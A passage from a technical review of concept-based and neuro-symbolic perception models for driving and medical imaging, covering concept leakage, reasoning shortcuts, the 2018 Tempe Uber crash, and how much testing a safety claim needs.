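The formal definition catches that case but fails when the true concepts already determine the class, because *H*(*y* | *c*) is then zero and the leakage must be zero whatever the model does. This applies to the sign benchmark if every class has its own code, and Havasi and colleagues treat the bird attributes as complete in the same sense. A predictor that recognised the sign and output its code would pass both measures, since its concept values would match the true ones on nearly every image.

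A May 2026 survey by Knab and colleagues, covering more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, separates a concept's semantics (what it should mean) from its grounding (how the model detects it in data). Leakage scores compare outputs with labels and classes, so researchers have to change what is in the image to study grounding.

### Concepts that occur together

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph of a bird. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still predicted two of these with high confidence after they removed the whole head.

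They suspected that the model was using one concept as a proxy for another, and tested this with artificial scenes that let them control how often two shapes appeared together. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a many-sided ball) always appeared together or not at all. On new scenes without this link, the model recognised the torus with 99.5 per cent accuracy but the icosphere with 43.1 per cent, because it had learned to detect only the torus and used it to predict both.

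Linking two concepts sometimes also lowered accuracy on a third. When cubes and cones always occurred together, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on cubes and to 80.7 per cent on cylinders. Heidemann and colleagues think this happened because the network no longer learned visual features that cubes and cylinders share. Using a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 18.3 points, which supports the modular design that Heidemann later used for traffic signs.

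An ordinary test set has the same correlations as the training set, so testing on it doesn't reveal the fault. Heidemann and colleagues propose splitting the test images into two groups for each pair of concepts. One group contains images with both concepts or neither, and the other contains images with exactly one. If a model has learned both concepts, its accuracy should be similar in the two groups. On the bird images, the accuracy gap was widest for the most strongly correlated pairs.

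On the German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough images for the comparison. For one of these pairs, the digits 1 and 2, removing the 1 from a sign hardly changed either score, while removing the 2 changed both.

A partial remedy is to give images that contain only one of the two concepts more weight in training. With a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent. It cannot help when two concepts always occur together, as the octagon and the stop symbol do. Driving models have a more severe form of this problem, in which training on labels and rules alone can teach a network entirely wrong concepts.

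### Evidence from the wrong part of the image

Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the bird attributes. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened in both independent and joint models, so preventing leakage does not ensure that a model predicts a concept from the right part of the image. The researchers add that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this question.

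Covering part of the image gives more direct evidence. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered either the region that shows a concept or a region that shows an unrelated one, and measured the average change in the concept's score. In a sound model, covering the concept's own region should change the score a lot, and covering the unrelated region should hardly change it.

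| Model and images | Change, matching region covered | Change, unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM, artificial shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On birds, the choice of which region to cover made almost no difference. The model could still report the colour of a hidden tail, which Raman and colleagues say it inferred from the body and head. Koh and colleagues' background test would not expose this, because it changes the scene but leaves the bird whole. The label-free CBM, which uses a language model to generate its concepts, had the highest species accuracy of the bird models Raman and colleagues tested, at 74.6 per cent, but was no better at telling the regions apart.

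The CBM for artificial shapes passes this test clearly. It had perfect accuracy, and the shapes in different positions were independent, so it could not rely on correlations between them. But when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside a concept's region, they could move that concept's score across the full range from 0 to 1. The CEM did better in this search, with an average change of 0.72, but much worse when they covered regions. An assessor's ranking of the two models would therefore depend on which test they used.

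Deeper concept predictors were more vulnerable to such changes. Those with three layers allowed shifts of at least 0.4, and those with seven allowed more than 0.9. Adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the training data, did not solve the problem. Training on more varied combinations of concepts did make scores steadier across ordinary images, which gives developers a reason to collect unusual examples.

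### Changing the concepts but not the class

An attacker can exploit this sensitivity without affecting the predicted class. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, search for a change to the image that alters the concepts as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same and changing no pixel by more than a small limit. The attack can erase a concept, introduce one, or do both at once.

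In the knee example, the altered X-ray looks the same as the original and gets the same grade, but the model reports a large bone spur. A doctor who trusted the concepts might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a spur that does not exist. Comparing only the model's grade with a second classifier's would not reveal the error. The concept layer therefore adds a risk of harm that a model showing only the grade would not have.

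Joint models were more vulnerable than sequential ones, and Sinha and colleagues attribute this to spurious links between concepts and classes. Their defence combines adversarial training with a schedule that trains only the concepts for the first half and the whole model afterwards. The attacks were deliberate, so the results matter most for a security argument and are little help in estimating how often rain or poor lighting would have the same effect.

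*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies a wider range of changes, both geometric and semantic, and reports the average number of concepts that switch state. It tracks concept scores separately from final predictions because the predicted class can stay the same while concepts change. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also treats resistance to leakage, to covered regions and to small changes as separate properties of a design.

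### Tests an assessor could demand

Average concept accuracy on an ordinary test set would not have revealed most of these faults. An assessor could ask for four further tests:

| Test | Result that counts against the concepts | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images that break the usual correlations | Much lower accuracy when a concept appears without its usual companion | Links among three or more concepts |
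| Covering regions of the image | The score survives when its own region is covered, or reacts as much to an unrelated one | Sensitivity to small changes |
| A leakage measure | Predicted concepts say more about the class than true ones | Concepts filled in from a recognised class |
| Intervention with true concept values | The class error rises or fails to fall | Whether the output responds to the named feature |

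The leakage test should come with proof that the label predictor receives only the concepts, because otherwise a design like ECBM would pass it. For a jointly trained model, the single-concept comparison of Margeloiu and colleagues is also useful, though it requires a new model for each concept. The intervention test should correct concepts one at a time as well as all together, because a person at work would rarely correct them all. If the safety case relies on human oversight, the test should also include some mistaken corrections.

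Leakage and intervention tests mainly support the claim that people can oversee the model or investigate its failures. They cannot show that the model uses the intended features, because a predictor that recognises the sign and then outputs the concept values assigned to it would pass both tests.

The other two tests could expose such a predictor, but they need new images or labels. Covering regions takes fairly little work for traffic signs because their layout is standardised, and Schwalbe and Schels had already labelled digits by their fixed positions. Breaking correlations takes more work because only 18 of the 903 concept pairs have usable images. Developers would have to make most of the test signs themselves, then show that the model responds to artificial signs much as it does to photographs of real ones.

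## Driving models that confuse pedestrians with red lights

The bird, knee and traffic sign models all learned from images with concept labels. These labels are expensive, and neuro-symbolic driving models, which combine a neural network with symbolic rules, usually learn without them. Developers write the rules that lead from concepts to actions, add a neural network to supply the concepts, and train the whole system on images paired only with the correct action.

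*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses a driving example to show how this training can go wrong. The vehicle must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the vehicle whenever it should. This is a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the actions are correct but the concepts don't have their intended meanings.

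DeepProbLog, a widely studied neuro-symbolic system, shows why training doesn't correct the mistake. It computes the probability of an action by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that require it. Suppose the network scores a scene 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The vehicle may go only if both are absent, so the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two scores gives the same result. Training adjusts the network only through this probability, so it doesn't move the network towards the correct concepts.

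### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

Marconato and colleagues count the possible shortcuts by treating a trained network as a mapping α from the true concepts *g* to the concepts it reports. If β is the rule that turns concepts into an action, the network always acts correctly when

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*)

for every combination *g* in the training data.

Two yes/no concepts, pedestrian and red light, give four kinds of scene. If the road has neither, the network must report neither, because any other report would stop the vehicle needlessly. In each of the other three scenes, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, because all three reports stop the vehicle. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from scenes to reports produce the correct action in every scene, but only one of them also reports the correct concepts in every scene.

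More images of the same four scenes would not lower the count, because it already assumes that every scene occurs and every action label is correct. If a scene is missing from training, the count rises, since the network can report any of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light for that scene. For example, if no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the count becomes 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

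The number of mappings also grows quickly with more concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, gives a similar example that includes green lights. Only one of its eight concept combinations lets the vehicle go. The other seven mean "stop", which allows 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings.

These counts measure how little a correct action proves about concepts, but not how often networks learn the wrong ones. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, looked for shortcuts in networks trained on arithmetic with handwritten digits. All 94 that appeared involved a product of zero. One zero makes a product zero whatever the other digit is, just as one pedestrian requires a stop whatever the light shows. Xu also identified twelve other results as ambiguous, but no shortcut appeared at any of them.

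### A new rule for the same concepts

Suppose a manufacturer reuses the trained network in an autonomous ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian. The table shows what happens if the network reports every pedestrian as a red light:

| True scene | Network reports | Action under the original rule | Action in an emergency | Correct action in an emergency |
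|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

In the last two scenes, the ambulance drives towards a person. The new rule is correct and the network has not changed, but the concept error that was harmless under the old rule is now dangerous.

Of the 27 mappings, 15 would make the ambulance drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian. With another 8, the ambulance would always stop for pedestrians but would also stop needlessly at red lights. The remaining 4 would make it act correctly in every scene.

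Training on both rules from the start would leave just those 4, provided that the system knows when there is an emergency and the training data includes every scene in both situations:

| True scene | Reports that fit the original rule | Reports that fit both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light, pedestrian or both | Red light |
| Pedestrian only | Red light, pedestrian or both | Pedestrian or both |
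| Both | Red light, pedestrian or both | Pedestrian or both |
| Number of mappings | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

All four identify pedestrians correctly. In an emergency the vehicle stops only for pedestrians, so the correct action indicates whether one is present. The network may still be wrong about the light when there is a pedestrian. Neither driving rule would expose that error, but it would matter if a third function used the same output to record where red lights are.

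In a safety case, tests of the vehicle's actions are good evidence that it stops when the original rule requires. However many correct stops the developers record, these tests cannsupport the claim that the model uses the intended features. The inference has an undercutting defeater, because a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights would still stop for both. The recorded reason for stopping would also be wrong in such a model.

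Even a direct test of the concepts may be too weak for a new use. Under the original rule, a developer could reasonably accept a network that often misses pedestrians at red lights, since the vehicle stops for the light anyway. But the ambulance needs high pedestrian recall in those scenes. Before reusing the network, its developers would have to identify the distinctions the new rule depends on and test them on labelled images, in this case by measuring pedestrian recall separately with and without a red light.

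Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that wrong concepts also undermine formal proofs. A proof that the vehicle always stops when the "pedestrian" output is on would not cover pedestrians whom the network reports as red lights.

### Action scores and concept scores

Researchers have measured this gap on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images with 16,082 for training and 4,572 for testing. The task is to predict which of four actions are safe: moving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. The images also have labels for 21 concepts, so researchers can withhold concept labels during training and use them later to check the concepts the model learned.

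*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepProbLog had a mean F1 score of 72 per cent across actions but only 34 per cent across concepts. F1 combines precision and recall. The network was also highly confident in its concept predictions, so its confidence did not reveal the errors.

The full set of driving rules allows such errors. Xu found that one of the 21 concepts, "road clear", means that there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle. A network could therefore label a person as a car without changing its output for "road clear".

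BDD-OIA can't easily show what happens under a new rule, because researchers cannot generate new scenes for it. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, therefore built SDD-OIA, a version with computer-generated traffic scenes. It belongs to their test suite, rsbench, which also includes arithmetic and logic tasks. They trained five types of model on SDD-OIA and tested them again under the ambulance rule:

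| Model | Action F1 (%) | Concept F1 (%) | Action F1 under the ambulance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| CBM with some concept labels | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Classifier using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The plain network had the best action score but one of the worst concept scores, so ranking the models by their actions would be a poor way to judge their concepts. The CBM, which received labels for nine important concepts on about 700 examples, had the best concept score. It also had the worst action score, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to its simple label predictor.

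The most informative results under the ambulance rule come from DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which applies its rules with fuzzy logic. Both contain explicit rules that researchers can replace, and their action scores fell by 18 and 10 points, respectively. The plain network and the CLIP classifier predict actions directly, so the drops in their scores don't isolate the effect of wrong concepts. The scores also have the weakness Burton noted, because they don't separate needless stops from missed pedestrians.

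*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), which also used SDD-OIA, reports that vision-language models fine-tuned to predict actions directly from images struggled to learn the driving rules. Fine-tuning did help them recognise concepts in unfamiliar scenes, which suggests using such a model for the concepts and keeping the written rules explicit.

Developers can also look for ambiguity before training. The rsbench tool countrss counts the mappings that fit a set of rules and training examples. It works for every task in the suite except BDD-OIA, the one with real road images. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) instead checks whether the constraints leave only the intended mapping. Passing this check would be useful evidence for a safety case, but the pedestrian example would fail it.

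### Concept labels and additional tasks

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If every training image has correct labels for all its concepts and the network reproduces them, it cannot be confusing one concept with another on those images. Leakage can still occur, and the network can still make mistakes on new images.

Fully labelling BDD-OIA takes 21 yes/no answers for each of 16,082 training images, or 337,722 answers. Partial labels cost less but leave some ambiguity. In the example with 27 mappings, labelling pedestrians but not red lights in every scene leaves 4 mappings. Labelling both concepts, but only in scenes with a pedestrian and no red light, leaves 9. Twenty independent yes/no concepts have more than a million possible combinations, so no dataset will cover them all. A large AI model could supply the labels more cheaply, but it would add errors. The overview by Marconato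 and colleagues lists concept labelling as having prevented all shortcuts on several simpler benchmarks but not on BDD-OIA.

Additional tasks can help, as the ambulance rule did, but each needs its own action labels and some add little. On a small set of handwritten digit examples from Marconato and colleagues, training a network to predict both the sum of two digits and which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut, while training it to predict the sum and the product leaves none. Similarly, a rule to stop at stop signs would give a driving model another reason to stop but wouldn't help it distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

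Developers can sometimes tighten the rules instead, for example by stating that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green and the network reports the green light correctly, the network can no longer report the pedestrian as a red light. But it could still report red lights as pedestrians, because that breaks no rule. According to the overview, nobody has yet tested this approach on the main benchmarks.

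Developers can also restrict what each output can depend on. If the "pedestrian" output received only the part of the image that might contain a pedestrian, and the "red light" output only the traffic light, only the correct one of the 27 mappings would remain. But to find those parts, developers would need hand-drawn boxes or a separate object detector, which the safety case would then depend on too.

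### A few labelled examples for each concept

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses prototypes to reduce the labelling work, starting with a few labelled images of each concept. The network turns each image into a point in its internal space, and the average of a concept's points becomes its prototype. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept. With two prototypes at squared distances of 1 and 3, for example, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The network must then learn to satisfy the rules while keeping images near the prototypes they resemble.

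On a task with handwritten digits, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4 to 96 per cent. On a task with coloured shapes, it rose from 25 to 94 per cent.

The gain on real road images was much smaller. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts on 126 BDD-OIA images, and concept F1 rose from 8 to 16 per cent. The variation between runs was about as large as the scores themselves. Their starting score was also far below the 34 per cent in the BEARS paper, although both used DeepProbLog on the same dataset. A single published concept score is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on that dataset.

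The theory behind prototypes assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters. If they do, one example of each concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image that contains it. Handwritten digits come close to meeting this assumption, but a street scene can contain a pedestrian, two cars and a traffic light, and the pedestrian may fill only a small part of the image. A safety case for a driving model would need evidence that the clusters are separate.

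*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) describes Soft-PNet, a newer method that makes prototypes easier to use. The method starts with a list of concept combinations that fit the rules. For each training image, the prototypes help select the combinations that best match its appearance, and the network learns from those. If a driving model used this method, an image labelled "stop" would start with three possible explanations, and examples of pedestrians and red lights would help choose between them.

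With one labelled example per concept, Soft-PNet reached 96 per cent accuracy on digits, compared with 27 per cent for an earlier method that searched without prototypes. It also took up to 50 per cent less time per pass through the training data than Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method. Galván-López and colleagues tested it on digits, small Sudoku boards and coloured shapes, but not on driving images.

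### Lower confidence in ambiguous concepts

BEARS addresses the false confidence without trying to remove the shortcuts. It trains several concept networks one after another, each trained to produce correct actions while predicting different concepts from the earlier networks. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another might label both as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives each concept a probability of 0.5, while both networks' predictions still lead to a stop. If the networks label green lights the same way, confidence in that concept stays high.

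A single network often cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because many neuro-symbolic systems treat concepts as independent given the image. If such a network assigns "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, it assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to a clear road, and so to driving on. Training penalises that output and pushes the network towards confident concept predictions, even if they are wrong. BEARS avoids the problem because each of its networks can assign a probability near 1 to stopping, while different networks predict different reasons for it.

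Marconato and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the error for all concepts together from 84 to 58 per cent. An ordinary ensemble, which makes its members differ without regard to the driving rules, reduced it only to 79 per cent. For the concepts that determine whether the car moves forward or stops, BEARS reduced the error from 75 to 14 per cent.

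An ambulance could use this information to pass a red light only when the probability of a pedestrian is very low. But 58 per cent is still a large error, and a developer would have to show that the pedestrian score in particular is reliable. BEARS also takes longer to train because it needs roughly five to ten concept networks. The overview describes a 2026 alternative, NeSyDM, which trains a single network that can represent links between concepts. NeSyDM matched or improved on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

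Better uncertainty estimates can also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because developers can ask people to label the concepts the model is least certain about first. On the task with coloured shapes, BEARS reached over 90 per cent concept accuracy after 50 label requests. DeepProbLog levelled off at about 75 per cent when it chose examples by its own uncertainty, which was no better than choosing them at random.

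## From a wrong label to a collision: the 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle did much the same as the ambulance that drives towards a pedestrian in the thought experiment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

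The vehicle used an ordinary object classifier with no concept bottleneck. It sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", so people could read its labels. The case is relevant because those labels were recorded, they were wrong, and the rest of the system acted on them.

### What the vehicle recorded

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left where there was no crosswalk. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

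| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
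| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software used an object's label to predict its path. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed, so each time it relabeled Herzberg, it had no record of her earlier movement.

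A stable label might not have helped. When the label was still "vehicle" 3.9 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel parallel to the car. Even with the correct label, "pedestrian", the software did not expect her to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from her observed speed, and only while that label persisted.

The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited its braking to 7 m/s² and the rate of increase in braking to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, more time than it had left. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, during which the software could check the danger or the human operator could take over. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent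 the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber switched it off whenever the test software was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

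Only the operator could still have prevented the collision, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about a second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators. It listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors. The NTSB treated the wrong labels as a limitation that Uber should have expected and managed.

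### What the readable labels were good for

The labels helped investigators trace the error from the classifier to the path prediction and then to the brakes. This supports the claim that readable outputs help people investigate failures, but gives little support to the claim that they help people oversee a system as it runs. The label changed several times in just over a second, too fast for anyone to read it and respond.

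A runtime monitor could have responded in time, for example by slowing the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing. But developers would first have to find out how often the labels of harmless objects keep changing, since Uber had delayed braking because of false alarms.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because that version differed in several ways, the simulation does not show which change would have been enough.

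A concept layer could have reported both a person and a bicycle instead of having to choose one label. That would have described Herzberg better, but it would have helped only if the path prediction used it. Tests of the classifier alone, however good its concepts, would not have revealed that another part of the software discarded her earlier positions.

### Tracing a hazard back to the classifier

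The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses much the same sequence as Burton, from a weakness in the network to hazardous behaviour by the car. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies this sequence to an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may not stop, but mistaking it for another sign that also requires a stop causes no hazard.

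Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, developed a way to work backwards from a hazard to requirements on the perception component. They found that existing safety cases made claims about crashes at one level and about detection rates at another, without an argument connecting the two. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a dangerous situation from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, such as approaching a stopped car.
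2. Work out which sequences of perception errors would cause a crash in that situation. They call the situation and these sequences together a hazardous misperception pattern.
3. Identify conditions that make the errors more likely without changing how the car should drive, such as poor light or a crowded scene.
4. For each condition, set a limit on how often the relevant error may occur in a single frame, meaning one image or lidar scan.

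For each pattern, the crash risk is the product of three probabilities:

risk = *P*(situation) × *P*(error sequence | situation) × *P*(crash | situation and error sequence).

Adding up the patterns, plus an allowance for any that the analysis missed, gives a limit for the whole component.

Salay and colleagues applied the method to a lidar detector approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. In the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds causes a crash, which is 5 frames at 10 frames per second. The car's tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If *p* is the miss rate per frame and misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is

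Σ (from *l* = 14 to 55) C(55, *l*) *p*ˡ (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ˡ.

They estimated *p* from real driving data and used the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval:

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 0.00206 |

Weighting the two limits by how often each kind of scene occurs gives an overall limit of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, they account for almost 90 per cent of the overall limit because their own upper limit is based on only 67 frames. Collecting more frames of crowded scenes would probably lower the calculated risk more than improving the detector would.

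The result also looks very different per frame than per kilometre. Salay and colleagues give a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. They assume one approach every 500 metres, so the same limit allows one crash per 5,000 km. The limit is cautious because it counts every sequence of 14 misses as a crash, but a carmaker would need a far lower one.

A requirement that counted only missed objects would have revealed little wrong in Tempe, because the system tracked Herzberg from first detection to impact. The important problem was that repeated label changes kept erasing the record of her path. An analyst can find this pattern only by knowing how the path prediction uses the labels.

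Concept requirements would belong under the fourth step. For the construction zone assistant, the relevant single-frame error is misclassifying a Roadwork sign. Recall requirements for the sign's colours, shape and symbol would sit below that, to keep the class error rate under its limit. A concept error that leaves the class unchanged would not count towards this hazard. Concept results could also help with the third step. For example, if the symbol's recall drops in low sun, the developers should treat low sun as a condition with its own limit.

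*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), from the same research project as the roadwork study, has come closest to putting readable evidence into such an argument. It presents software that learns rules linking perception errors to groups of driving conditions, such as clear weather on a city street by day with a certain image contrast. The error rate in each group is evidence for the safety case, and the same rules serve as a runtime monitor. However, the rules describe only the surroundings, not which features the classifier uses.

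*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) traces a similar chain for automated valet parking. It starts from a collision with a pedestrian and works back to the conditions that affect each stage, such as fog for detection and a wet surface for braking.

### Ten frames of the same sign

The calculation for the stopped car assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues warn that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

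An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose the construction zone assistant sees each Roadwork sign in ten frames and fails to prompt the driver only if it misses the sign in all ten. Its miss rate is 0.002 per frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.002¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷, which is negligible. Now suppose that 1 sign in 1,000 is unreadable in every frame because of mud, glare or an unfamiliar design:

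| Invented figures | Independent misses | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Signs unreadable in every frame | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Miss rate per frame, other signs | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Miss rate per frame, all signs | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Chance of a miss straight after a miss | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Chance of missing a sign in all ten frames | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.001 |

Both classifiers would get the same score in a test on single frames, but one of them misses 1 sign in 1,000 in every frame, so more frames would not help. Developers can tell them apart by testing on sequences and measuring how often one miss follows another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this probability and the overall failure rate as separate unknowns.

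Suppose that a driver who gets no prompt overlooks the roadworks 1 time in 10, and that 1 in 100 of those cases ends in a collision. With a missed-sign rate of 0.001, the risk is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one collision per million approaches. A fleet that makes 100,000 approaches a day would have a collision about every ten days.

Even the driver's 1 in 10 may be too optimistic. Low sun that blinds the camera can also dazzle the driver. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in automated systems that rarely fail. After the assistant has prompted a driver correctly at hundreds of roadworks, the driver may well stop looking for the signs.

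Real tests have found errors that persist across frames. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a car approaching a stop sign at 25 mph with a person partly blocking the view. The perception system consistently failed to detect the sign, which led to an unsafe condition. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) handles this risk by reserving part of the risk budget for situations in which detection always fails, then allowing for correlation over time in the rest. The invented example has the same structure and reserves 0.001 for unreadable signs.

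Some failures develop gradually, for instance as another object moves in front of the one the car needs to see. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames. It identified missed objects better than an equivalent single-frame monitor. The paper proposes it as a warning signal that takes little compute, not as sufficient protection by itself.

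A concept layer could reduce the risk from some unreadable signs. With separate concepts for upward and downward triangles, a missed symbol produces an invalid code, and the assistant could then prompt the driver as a precaution. If this check caught a share *d* of the unreadable signs, the chance of missing one would fall from 0.001 to 0.001 × (1 − *d*). But if the concepts form a valid code for the wrong sign, as when a Roadwork sign was misclassified as a Yield sign, the same error would occur in all ten frames.

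### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a classifier passes *n* independent trials in a row. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the tester can rule out any *p* for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A test with no failures therefore cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A single failure raises this limit to about 4.7/*n*.

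To claim that the assistant misses no more than 1 Roadwork sign in 1,000, its developers would need to test it on about 3,000 different signs without a complete miss. Ten frames each of 300 signs would count as only 300 trials and support a limit of 1 in 100. The signs must also resemble those that cars will encounter, including dirty and damaged ones.

Uber's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test fleet, none of which involved a test vehicle hitting a pedestrian. Taken at face value, this record supports an upper limit of 3/50,000, or about one such collision in 17,000 trips. But it is poor evidence about the software, because human operators could step in and Uber kept changing the system. Most trips may also not have included the situation that killed Herzberg. The relevant number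 of trials is the number of times the software handled, without human help, someone crossing away from a crosswalk, especially at night and with a bicycle.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied road logs that record failures without identifying each as a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also point out that a safe outcome after a monitor brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

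Concept outputs could add detail to these logs, such as whether the classifier missed a symbol or a shape. Someone would still have to establish what was really on the road, because the classifier's record may be wrong, as it was in Tempe.

### Can concept evidence reduce the testing?

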